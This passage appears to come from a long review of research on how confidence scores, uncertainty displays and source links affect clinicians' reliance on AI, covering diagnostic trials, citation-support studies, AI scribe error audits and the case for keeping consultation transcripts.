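If both rows are right, the researchers measured the effect of high scores on accuracy about 30 times as precisely as the effect of low scores. For trust, agreement and time, they measured both effects with almost the same precision. Swapping two of the numbers in this table would make the precision almost the same for accuracy too, so the table probably has those two numbers in each other's places.

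The conclusion depends on whether the p-values or the accuracy figures were swapped. If the p-values were swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points with low confidence scores, and high scores did no detectable harm. If the accuracy figures were swapped, the 8.7-point fall came with high scores. Even the second result would not establish overreliance, because Rezaeian and colleagues report overall accuracy, not how often clinicians accepted wrong suggestions.

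Another problem is that participants always saw suggestions without scores before suggestions with them, so practice, fatigue or growing familiarity with the AI could explain some of the changes. For example, stress rose when the tumour highlighting appeared, but by then participants had already worked through 30 images.

Order matters less when comparing low and high scores, because both appeared in the same stages. But the scores belonged to different images. An image that gets a low score from the software may also look ambiguous to a radiologist, who might trust the suggestion less and take longer even without seeing the score. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to show the same images to some clinicians with scores and to others without.

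### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

The best evidence that a display can help comes from Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that flawed advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points. To test a remedy, the same group, Qazi and colleagues, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

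The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

In their registered plan, Qazi and colleagues set the light's colour by averaging the confidence ratings that three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models give 100%.

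Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 85% and 80% average 87%, so the light is red. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 95% average 93%, so the light is orange. A single rating of 99% prevents a green light. This rule makes the display cautious by design, since most recommendations will carry a warning.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly as large as the harm from flawed advice in the earlier trial. This is much stronger evidence than the ultrasound study provides, because physicians were randomly assigned to the groups and the reviewers who scored their answers did not know which group each physician was in.

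The rise in scores could have come from the benchmark figure, the traffic light or the combination, because all the physicians in the second group saw both cues. The benchmark figure may well have mattered. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated overall accuracy affected people's trust more than its confidence in individual predictions did. To separate the effects of the cues, a trial would need four groups, shown neither cue, only the benchmark figure, only the traffic light, or both.

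Even testing a group with only the traffic light would not show that the colours carried useful information, because a red or orange light might only remind doctors to think for themselves. In that case, a permanent warning would work as well. Researchers could test this with a group that saw the same colours in random order.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those would be about 15 points. But a cautious display may also lead doctors to reject good advice, so the average could combine a loss on the sound recommendations with a larger gain on the flawed ones.

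The planted errors probably made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating the advice, which ChatGPT-5.1 had supplied, so it had a fair chance of detecting errors that researchers had planted. It may give high ratings to errors it makes itself, and the other two models may make the same errors.

Errors were also far more common than they should be in a clinic. Suppose a red light appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. When half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights are justified. When only 5 in 100 are wrong, 4 red lights are justified and 19 are false alarms. Doctors who learn that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, and a 75-minute experiment is too short to show whether they would.

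### Marks on words, on steps or on the whole answer

A single light covers a whole recommendation, but some statements in a long answer are usually more doubtful than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether more detailed marks help. The 192 participants were US adults who had a degree and some experience of LLMs but did not have a medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of gpt-4o-mini's answers, four of them right and four wrong. The wrong answers were the model's own errors. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before they decided.

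One group of 48 saw no sign of uncertainty, and the other three groups of 48 saw different displays:

| Display | What participants saw | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar with one percentage | The model's stated uncertainty |
| Steps | A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each | The model's stated uncertainty, after an adjustment |
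| Words | Red shading, darker for less certain words | Token probabilities |

The word marks increased how often participants accepted the AI's answer, from 67% without marks to 73% with them. The other two displays had no detectable effect on agreement.

This seems odd, because the red shading was meant to mark uncertainty. One possible explanation is that an LLM assigns high probabilities to most words in a fluent answer, even a wrong one, so few words are shaded red and the rest may look as though someone has checked them. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test this explanation.

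Agreement with the AI rose by about 6 percentage points both when it was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Since half the answers were wrong, the extra correct decisions and extra errors cancelled out. Accuracy was 65% with marked words and 66% without.

The same 6-point rise in agreement would look better with a more accurate AI. If 90 of 100 answers were right, it would add about five right decisions and about half an error. But reviewers would still miss a larger share of the AI's errors than before, and catching those errors is why a hospital needs reviewers.

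With the step diagram, participants clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without it, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less sure of their own answers. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

Villavicencio and colleagues reasonably regard this fall in checking as a warning to designers, but the diagram may mainly have saved people from searches they did not need. People who saw it searched the web for 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group without marks searched for 34% of questions overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. Both groups accepted 52% of the wrong answers.

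However, none of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. The questions may have been too hard. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right. A doctor could better judge what a search found, so these findings are a poor guide to clinicians' accuracy with the same displays.

The displays also differed in ways other than their level of detail. The word marks used token probabilities, while the other two used the model's statements about itself, and a diagram presents information quite differently from a bar or a shaded paragraph. Because the researchers wanted each display to resemble current practice, the experiment compares three realistic designs but cannot show whether the level of detail caused the differences in results.

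### When the scores are too high or too low

Users could compensate for a misleading score if they noticed it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 online participants who identified whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each of 10 practice photos and 30 that counted, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer.

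The "AI" was a script written to be right 70% of the time. Only its stated confidence varied between groups, averaging 60% in one (too low), 70% in another (accurate on average) and 80% in the third (too high).

| Average confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

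Participants relied on the confidence scores they saw, and they did worse when the scores were too high or too low. Scores that were too high led them to follow more wrong advice, raising the paper's measure of overreliance from 28% to 41%. Scores that were too low led them to dismiss more correct advice, raising the measure of underreliance from 73% to 83%.

After the ten practice photos, only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that its confidence scores were miscalibrated. Most thought the scores were about right, and the three groups reported similar levels of trust. Participants weren't told whether their practice answers were correct, but clinicians often lack prompt feedback too, since a patient's final diagnosis may take weeks to emerge.

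Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new participants. They told them before the practice photos whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback after each photo. About three-quarters of the participants who saw miscalibrated scores now recognized the miscalibration.

The warning hardly improved participants' decisions. With the overconfident AI, it reduced overreliance from 41% to 32% but raised underreliance from 73% to 80%. Accuracy improved by 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 points without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ideally, participants would have subtracted about ten points from each score and otherwise treated the AI as before. Instead, they lost trust in its answers as well as its scores, although the answers were equally accurate with and without the warning.

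Identifying a city is very different from making a diagnosis, and people may be more careful when a patient could be harmed. The scores were also only ten points off on average, while those from medical LLMs are sometimes much further off. Still, clinicians have no obvious way to detect a modest bias in a score unless someone tracks the AI's results and tells them, and the second experiment suggests that telling them is not enough.

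The results also show how a vendor could make doctors use its product more without making it more accurate. In this experiment, adding 20 points to the scores raised adoption from 40% to 70%.

### When the scores are right

Calibrating confidence scores may help users, but the evidence is mixed. In the photo experiment, participants improved most when the scores matched the AI's accuracy. Nizri and colleagues, however, found that calibration alone changed neither trust nor behaviour.

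One experiment used rain forecasts with 150 online workers, and another used loans with 175. In the first, participants saw the probability of rain on 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, they read about 20 borrowers and rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the probability of repayment and could revise their rating. Participants learned the actual outcome each time. The probabilities came from neural networks, so the errors were real model errors.

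Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Participants who saw the calibrated probabilities reported about the same level of trust as those who saw the original ones. The correlation between the probabilities and people's decisions hardly changed.

This result does not really conflict with the photo experiment, because the two measured different things. Correlation shows whether people cancel more readily on days with higher probabilities, but not whether they cancel too often overall. If a system added ten points to every forecast and people cancelled somewhat more every day, the correlation could stay the same. Calibration usually preserves the order of the forecasts, so it was unlikely to change the correlation much. The photo experiment measured how often people followed the advice and how often they were right, and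 both changed.

Nizri and colleagues suggest another reason why accurate probabilities may not lead to matching decisions. According to prospect theory, an influential account of choice under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The usual formula for how likely a stated probability *p* feels is:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers took from a survey of US respondents, a probability of 90% feels like 79% and one of 10% feels like 17%. For people to act as if the chance were 79%, a system should therefore display about 90%.

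The researchers applied an approximate version of this correction to the calibrated probabilities. In both experiments, people's decisions then followed the predictions more closely than they did with the calibrated probabilities alone. Reported trust did not change.

In a hospital, this correction would mean deliberately showing doctors the wrong probability. If the display showed 90% when the real chance was 79%, a doctor who wrote that number in a patient's record or read it to the patient would be giving false information. Following the predictions more closely also does not necessarily improve decisions, because a doctor who has information the AI lacks should sometimes depart from them.

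Exaggerating an AI's confidence can help users who give too little weight to good advice. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. The German dermatologists who rejected most of the AI's correct advice might have benefited from this. The participants in the photo experiment did not benefit, because they were already following the advice fairly often. A vendor would have to know whether its users gave the advice too little weight, and the right amount of exaggeration would change as they gained experience.

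### More trust and faster reviews

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports apparent success with software that outlines areas of infection on MRI scans of the spine, which surgeons use to plan operations. The software also produces a coloured map of where the outline may be wrong. To make the map, it runs the model many times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the combined result is at each point.

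Nine physicians at three levels of seniority each reviewed 30 scans. They saw the AI's outline on every scan and the uncertainty map on a random half. The errors in the outlines were the model's own. With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among residents, the least senior group, but this may reflect individual differences because there were only three physicians at each level.

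This was not clearly a gain. The same model drew the outlines in both conditions, so the map did not make them more accurate. By design, a third of the scans had good outlines, a third had middling ones and a third had poor ones. A useful map should have raised trust in the good outlines and lowered it in the poor ones. Duan and colleagues report only the average, which would also rise if physicians trusted all the outlines more.

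Physicians rated the outlines higher when they could see the map, with an average quality score of 3.7 compared with 3.4 without it. The map may have helped them recognize good work, or the sophisticated display may have made the software seem more competent.

The faster reviews are just as ambiguous. Physicians may have spent less time on sound areas and still found the same number of errors, or they may have looked only at the coloured areas and risked missing errors elsewhere. Physicians in the study rated the outlines but did not correct them, so the number of errors they would have found in either condition is unknown.

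The map was fairly good. In four of the five scans on which the AI had obviously failed, the map highlighted the area the AI got wrong. In the fifth, a physician who relied on the map would have looked in the wrong place or not looked at all. Five scans are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

Duan and colleagues also propose using the scores to decide which scans a senior physician must review. Scans with low average uncertainty would go straight to automated measurement and surgical planning. In their test on 50 patients, the uncertainty cut-off flagged 84% of unreliable outlines (confidence interval 62% to 95%). About one in ten of the outlines it passed was unreliable, and under this plan such errors could reach the surgeon without mandatory review.

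### Confident errors

In a study by Wang and colleagues, five medical experts reviewed nine images of blood cells, each shown with an AI classification and an uncertainty score. The AI was right with low uncertainty on three images, wrong with high uncertainty on three, and deliberately made wrong with low uncertainty on three. The experts agreed with the AI in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong classifications.

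The study shows that experts can accept wrong classifications even when they see a score. It had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores helped or hurt.

The researchers then showed the experts which parts of each image had made the AI uncertain. This generally raised the experts' confidence in right classifications and lowered it in wrong ones with high uncertainty. When the AI was confident but wrong, the effect was mixed, and in four cases an expert became more confident in a wrong answer. All four said the AI's reasons for doubt matched their own, which may have led them to trust it even though it was wrong.

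One explanation that fits these results is that clinicians have limited time and attention, and confidence scores change where they direct them. They would check suggestions with low scores more closely and the rest less closely, and so find more of the errors that have low scores but fewer of those that have high scores.

Suppose an AI makes 100 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong, and a clinician without scores catches half of the errors. When she sees scores, she catches 80% of the errors with low scores but only 30% of those with high scores. The total depends on how the errors are divided between the two:

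| Errors with low scores | Errors with high scores | Caught among low scores | Caught among high scores | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 of 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 of 10 |

The same clinician using the same display does better than she would without scores in the first row and worse in the last. In general, if a share *r* of the errors have low scores, showing the scores increases the number of errors caught when:

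*r* × gain > (1 − *r*) × loss

Here the gain is 30 percentage points (from 50% to 80%) and the loss is 20 points (from 50% to 30%), so *r* must be above 40%. In the old dictation experiment, the gain and loss were about equal, so *r* had to be above 50%.

The traffic light probably had a high *r* because three capable LLMs were rating recommendations with serious mistakes deliberately added. In the blood-cell study, *r* was one half by design.

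The calculation leaves out correct suggestions. A low score on a correct diagnosis takes up the clinician's time and may lead them to reject it, as happened with the underconfident AI in the photo experiment. A developer could raise *r* to 100% by giving every suggestion a low score, but the scores would then not help clinicians tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

A clinician who studies a doubtful image for longer may still not know the answer. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions, partly because people needed knowledge that the model lacked. Lack of knowledge may also be why the marked answers did not help Villavicencio and colleagues' participants, who had no medical jobs. Showing confidence should help most where the AI and the clinician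 tend to make different mistakes.

The evidence for this explanation is still indirect. Clinicians took longer when ultrasound suggestions had low scores and less time overall when MRI scans had uncertainty maps, but neither study tracked where they looked. A direct test would also need to count errors caught at high and low scores separately, with and without the display, and the experiments did not do this.

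### What nobody has tried with clinicians

The experiments cover many kinds of display, but most of the careful comparisons used people without clinical training:

| Study | Display | Participants | AI's errors | Evidence on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Percentage for each diagnosis | 28 clinicians | Natural | Accuracy, but with a fixed order and doubtful figures |
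| Qazi and colleagues | Benchmark accuracy and traffic light | 72 physicians | Planted | Higher scores, from a randomized trial |
| Duan and colleagues | Uncertainty map | 9 physicians | Natural | None, only ratings and time |
| Wang and colleagues | Uncertainty score, then an explanation | 5 medical experts | Natural | Agreement, with no group without scores |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Marks on the answer, its steps or its words | 192 people without medical jobs | Natural | No reliable change in accuracy |
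| Li and colleagues | Scores too high, too low or right on average | 252 members of the public | Planted | Less improvement with miscalibrated scores |
| Nizri and colleagues | Calibrated, uncalibrated and corrected probabilities | 325 members of the public | Natural | Correlation with predictions, not accuracy |

The most important gap is that none of these experiments measured whether confidence scores help clinicians catch errors an LLM makes on its own in a diagnosis or draft note. The trial in Pakistan comes closest, but its planted errors may have been unusually easy for other models to detect. Researchers could fill the gap by collecting real errors from a current model and showing the same cases to clinicians with and without scores. Because a good model makes few errors, they would need either many cases or a higher share of wrong answers than a clinic would normally see.

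None of these studies tested confidence marks on individual words or reasoning steps with clinicians, although such marks seem most useful for long text like that produced by ambient AI scribes and diagnostic chatbots. It is also unknown whether clinicians would notice a miscalibrated score any better than the public did. Their knowledge of the subject should help, but they would have less time to compare scores with outcomes.

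Another untested combination is showing a confidence score to clinicians who have already given their own answer. Participants in the photo and loan experiments answered before they saw the AI's output, while those in the ultrasound and medical-question experiments did not. Answering first might protect clinicians from errors the AI makes with high confidence, because they would have their own opinion to defend. It might also make them ignore a high score on a correct suggestion. A trial that varied both the score and the order could separate these effects.

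## Can an AI statement be traced to its source, and does tracing help?

Software can now attach a source to nearly every sentence an AI tool writes, so clinicians can check it. But the source often supports only part of the sentence, and in experiments with the public, most people rarely or never opened it. No study appears to have compared how many errors clinicians catch with and without source links, so it is unknown whether the links help them catch more.

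Traceability can mean linking a sentence in a note to the words and audio it is based on, a medical claim to a publication, or a finished document to a log of who or what wrote each part. One kind of link can exist without the others. For example, a note may have a complete log of edits but no link to the conversation.

### From a note to the conversation

A speech recognizer can store a start time for each word, and other software labels who is speaking. Clicking a line of the transcript can then replay the matching few seconds of audio. Tracing the note back to the transcript is harder, because an LLM writes the note in new words and may not record which remarks each sentence came from.

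One solution is to match sentences by meaning afterwards. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a tool that does this for summaries of patients' records. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the summary sentence with every sentence in the original note:

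similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two lists. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The tool links to the sentence with the highest score and classifies the match as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70. Clicking the link opens the original note with that sentence highlighted. The same method could link a note to a transcript.

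"Verified" means only that the AI statement and the source sentence are similar. "Continue chemotherapy" could score highly against "I had chemotherapy some years ago" because both mention chemotherapy, even though the second does not support the first. The tool also shows only one source sentence, so if a summary takes a drug from one line and its dose from another, the link can confirm only the drug or the dose.

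A sentence in a clinical note can be true without a link to the transcript, because clinicians add information after examining the patient, taking measurements or reading the chart. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates this information from what is in the transcript.

### From a claim to a publication

Chatbots that cite the literature usually use retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software searches a collection of documents and gives the best passages to an LLM, which writes an answer and cites them.

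Early tools often cited papers that did not exist. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, researchers could confirm only 60 of 162 references from a chat tool built on GPT-4. Newer models mostly cite real papers, but not always the right ones. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three LLMs on unsolved biomedical questions and had two LLMs judge the citations. About 11% of the real citations pointed to the wrong paper according to one judge, and 16% according to the other. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full text.

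Partial support is more common. *MedCite* (2025) measures it with two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements that their sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of sources that support at least part of their statement. Suppose a chatbot recommends 10 mg of a drug for adults with diabetes and cites one source, which recommends the drug for these patients but gives no dose. Precision is then 100% and recall is 0%. A reader who sees the drug's name in the source may not notice that the dose is missing.

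*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen LLMs on 222 questions about heart and diabetes guidelines, with instructions to support every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked whether the quotations were real, and an LLM judged whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a real quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

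When the researchers searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, they found full support for 85.1% of its claims. Most of the poorly supported claims were therefore not invented, and Opus 5 often had the evidence but quoted too little of it. A clinician would still have to open the guideline to check such claims, which the quotations were supposed to make unnecessary.

Poor support can have other causes. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) distinguishes cases where the software found the right document but misread it, cases where it did not find the document, and cases where the records never contained the answer. The study's reviewers could tell these apart because they also saw the documents that the software had retrieved but not cited. A clinician who sees only the cited document cannot make these distinctions.

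An AI model may cite a passage that was not the source of its statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the inner workings of a retrieval-augmented model and found that whether it attached a citation was separate from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A model could therefore generate a statement from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that looks suitable.

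A statement can be supported by its source and still be wrong, because the source may be poor. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews at the top of the results. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that cited them. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages gave that advice. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews' accuracy against criteria written by physicians, and accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the overviews. Overviews lacked citations more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

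### From a document to its authors

The third connection is a version history. The record system saves the AI's draft, then logs who made each change and when. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows which words came from the AI and which from the clinician.

Tracing an AI statement works only if the hospital keeps the draft and knows which software produced it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and could not get a version identifier for any of them. If a hospital finds that a scribe keeps making the same mistake, a log without version numbers will not show which other notes to recheck.

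A log also cannot show how carefully anyone read the note. If a clinician pastes in text from a separate chatbot, the log may list it as the clinician's own writing.

### Errors and edits in scribe notes

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used physicians' ratings and edit records. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. They rated 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit, so the errors counted were ones that arose in real use and that the physicians noticed. Of these drafts, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented statements, and another 9.3% mistakenly included or misattributed something from the conversation. In 19 drafts (5.3%), a physician judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

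The vendor supplied edit figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The physicians signed one note in seven unchanged. This was not necessarily careless, because they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, and the unedited notes may have been among those. The study did not compare the two sets of figures, so it is unclear whether they were.

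The percentage is a poor measure of how carefully someone reviewed the note. It is the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the final note. Changing "left" to "right" in a 300-word note counts as 0.3%, while adding 60 words of unimportant detail to the same note counts as 17%.

In a survey of UK general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 scribe users reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of them. These figures rely on memory and leave out errors the doctors missed.

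Fox and colleagues used AI models to look for errors instead of depending on the signing clinician to notice them. In June and August 2026, they ran 142 consultations through the three scribes and collected 565 notes. Most of the consultations came from existing UK and US collections, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves, many with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Claude Opus 5 looked for possible errors the scribes themselves had made. It and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples of the remaining errors and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12.

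That rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. For 115 of the notes, the researchers had the stricter model review the same possible errors again, this time counting any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A hospital comparing two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know what each vendor counted as an error.

### What the note leaves out

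A clinical note is meant to leave out some of the conversation. *For the record* explains that transcription aims at fidelity, while writing a note requires judgement about what to omit. But AI scribes also omit things that matter. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions by all six products it compared. In Fox and colleagues' audit, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the doctor's advice but not the diagnosis.

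Source links cannot reveal facts that are missing from a note, so checking for omissions has to start with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that LLMs were close to chance at spotting omissions when they simply compared the transcript with the note. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but no method came close to finding all the omissions.

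A note can also omit the reasons behind a decision. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online post by a rehabilitation clinician who had received an AI-generated discharge summary. The summary listed the patient's new drugs but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or record whether the patient had had a seizure that might justify an anticonvulsant. Even if every sentence in such a summary linked correctly to the record, the next clinician would still not know whether to stop the drugs.

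### From possible to definite

Doctors write "possible pneumonia" when the evidence is incomplete, and that word may determine whether the next step is another scan or immediate treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether LLMs preserve such words. The researchers collected 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Software identified 9,184 findings or conditions in them, each with a phrase that placed it at one of five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, or mentioned only as something to check.

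Three LLMs (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. When a condition appeared in the new text, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned 38% to 45% of these conditions into definite statements and made only 1% to 2% more doubtful. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but even in the best case they kept the original level only 63% of the time.

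Without the extra instruction, Gemini's summaries kept 50% of the conditions and stated 46% of those with the right level of doubt, so they fully preserved only 23% of the original statements. The instruction raised that share to 39%. When asked directly, Gemini identified the right level 78% of the time, so evidently much of the doubt was lost in rewriting.

There is reason for some caution about the exact percentages. More than a third of the phrases were plain denials, such as "no" or "denies", which express certainty, and the main results combine all five levels. Human reviewers found that the software had extracted 82% of a sample correctly. The models were also rewriting finished documents rather than drafting notes from conversations. But Fox and colleagues found a similar fault in all three scribes, which sometimes recorded planned tests as done. In one case, the patient still had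 to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as performed that day.

### One invented allergy

In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, a doctor asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, and the answer was inaudible on the recording. One scribe's note listed a definite allergy to aspirin.

If that note had source links, the link for the allergy entry might lead to the doctor's question, as the closest match in the transcript. A clinician who clicked on it would see a question followed by a gap and could ask the patient again, but one who didn't would see an ordinary allergy entry with a source beside it and might sign the note.

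A year later, the patient arrives at an emergency department with a suspected heart attack, for which doctors normally give aspirin. Another AI tool summarizes his record and lists the allergy. Its link leads to the signed note, where the wording matches exactly, so the tool classes the statement as verified. The doctor's signature in the log makes it look as if a doctor established the allergy. If the hospital has deleted the recording and the transcript, nobody can discover that the patient's answer was missing.

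Each link in this example works as designed, but the second does not help because it stops at the document that contains the error. Summaries of old records need links that continue past the signed note to the original conversation, at least for allergies and other entries that could change emergency treatment.

### Having a link and using it

Readers can use a link to catch an error only if they open it, the source shows the error and they notice it. If they open 10% of links at random, they will catch at most 10% of the errors this way, however good the sources are.

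*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 study in which 303 online participants put their own questions to GPT-4 and received answers with no citations, one or five. Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and a check meant only hovering over a number to see a web address. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the addresses came at random from other people's questions, though they trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones.

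Sources can nevertheless improve decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 members of the public answered difficult factual questions with the help of LLM answers, some right and some wrong. The table shows how often participants' own answers were right:

| | LLM wrong, no sources | LLM wrong, sources | LLM right, no sources | LLM right, sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
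| Answer only | 21.8% | 31.8% | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Answer with explanation | 17.2% | 23.1% | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Sources reduced overreliance without causing people to reject good answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the LLM was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they had links but did not click. Those who clicked may already have been more careful or suspicious, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. These sources were also real and mostly relevant, which clinicians cannot assume about the citations in a typical AI answer.

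The studies with clinicians are less informative. Parambath and colleagues showed their tool to 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians between November 2023 and January 2024, using synthetic records. Participants gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but the researchers did not measure whether participants found errors. In a pilot reported in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on summaries with source links often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy, but the summaries alone might have saved as much time.

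In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports that placed the text beside the charts it described. The layout helped them find the evidence, but reviews took as long as before because the physicians still had to check everything.

Source links probably save time only when clinicians check selectively. Parambath and colleagues' participants looked up statements that seemed important or surprising. A cardiologist who did the same would probably catch the mistaken line about chemotherapy that *Transforming Cardiology with AI* found in one draft. She might not check a line in Fox and colleagues' audit that gave paracetamol as "500mg up to four times daily", because it looks routine. The doctor had prescribed up to twice that dose.

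Some displays may even discourage checking, as the diagram of an AI's reasoning did in the experiment with medical questions.

Medical students have asked for sources. In *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, Ng, Siu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 first-year students at King's College London an anatomy chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4o. The chatbot provided no references. Students rated its information above that of textbook handouts and web searches, but in focus groups many hesitated to trust it fully because they could not trace its answers to a source.

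The students were right to want a way to check, but the experiment with random citations suggests that references might have reassured them regardless of quality. Ng and colleagues similarly warn that citation buttons can make a chatbot look trustworthy without making it so. A school that adds references to a chatbot should therefore have students open some of them and judge whether they support the answer.

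### Should hospitals keep the transcript?

Nobody can trace a note back to the consultation if the hospital has deleted the transcript. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, argue for keeping transcripts so that independent reviewers can audit care against set criteria. A note may record only the decision, while a transcript can also show which alternatives the doctor mentioned and what the patient wanted. The transcript could also help a doctor defend advice that followed the guidelines.

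The first objection to keeping transcripts is privacy. Patients, especially in psychiatry, reveal things they would not want stored, and some may say less if they know a record will be kept. Doctors may fear that managers will use the record to discipline them or that lawyers will obtain it for a lawsuit, which is legally easier in some places than in others. Doctors may also start tailoring what they say to an auditor rather than to the patient.

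Misrai and colleagues acknowledge these risks and propose safeguards. Hospitals would delete the audio after a short period, for instance once the clinician has validated the transcript, and replace patients' names with codes in the transcripts they keep. Audits meant for learning would stay separate from discipline. The paper is a policy proposal, and the only trial they cite is their own pilot study.

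Nobody can verify the transcript once the audio is deleted, which is an acknowledged drawback of deleting it early. Speech recognizers drop and replace words, so a transcript can contain the same error as the note. If the software had guessed "aspirin" where the patient's answer was inaudible, the transcript would appear to confirm a false allergy in the note. Deleting the audio as soon as a clinician approves the transcript also makes it impossible to audit how well the clinician checked it.

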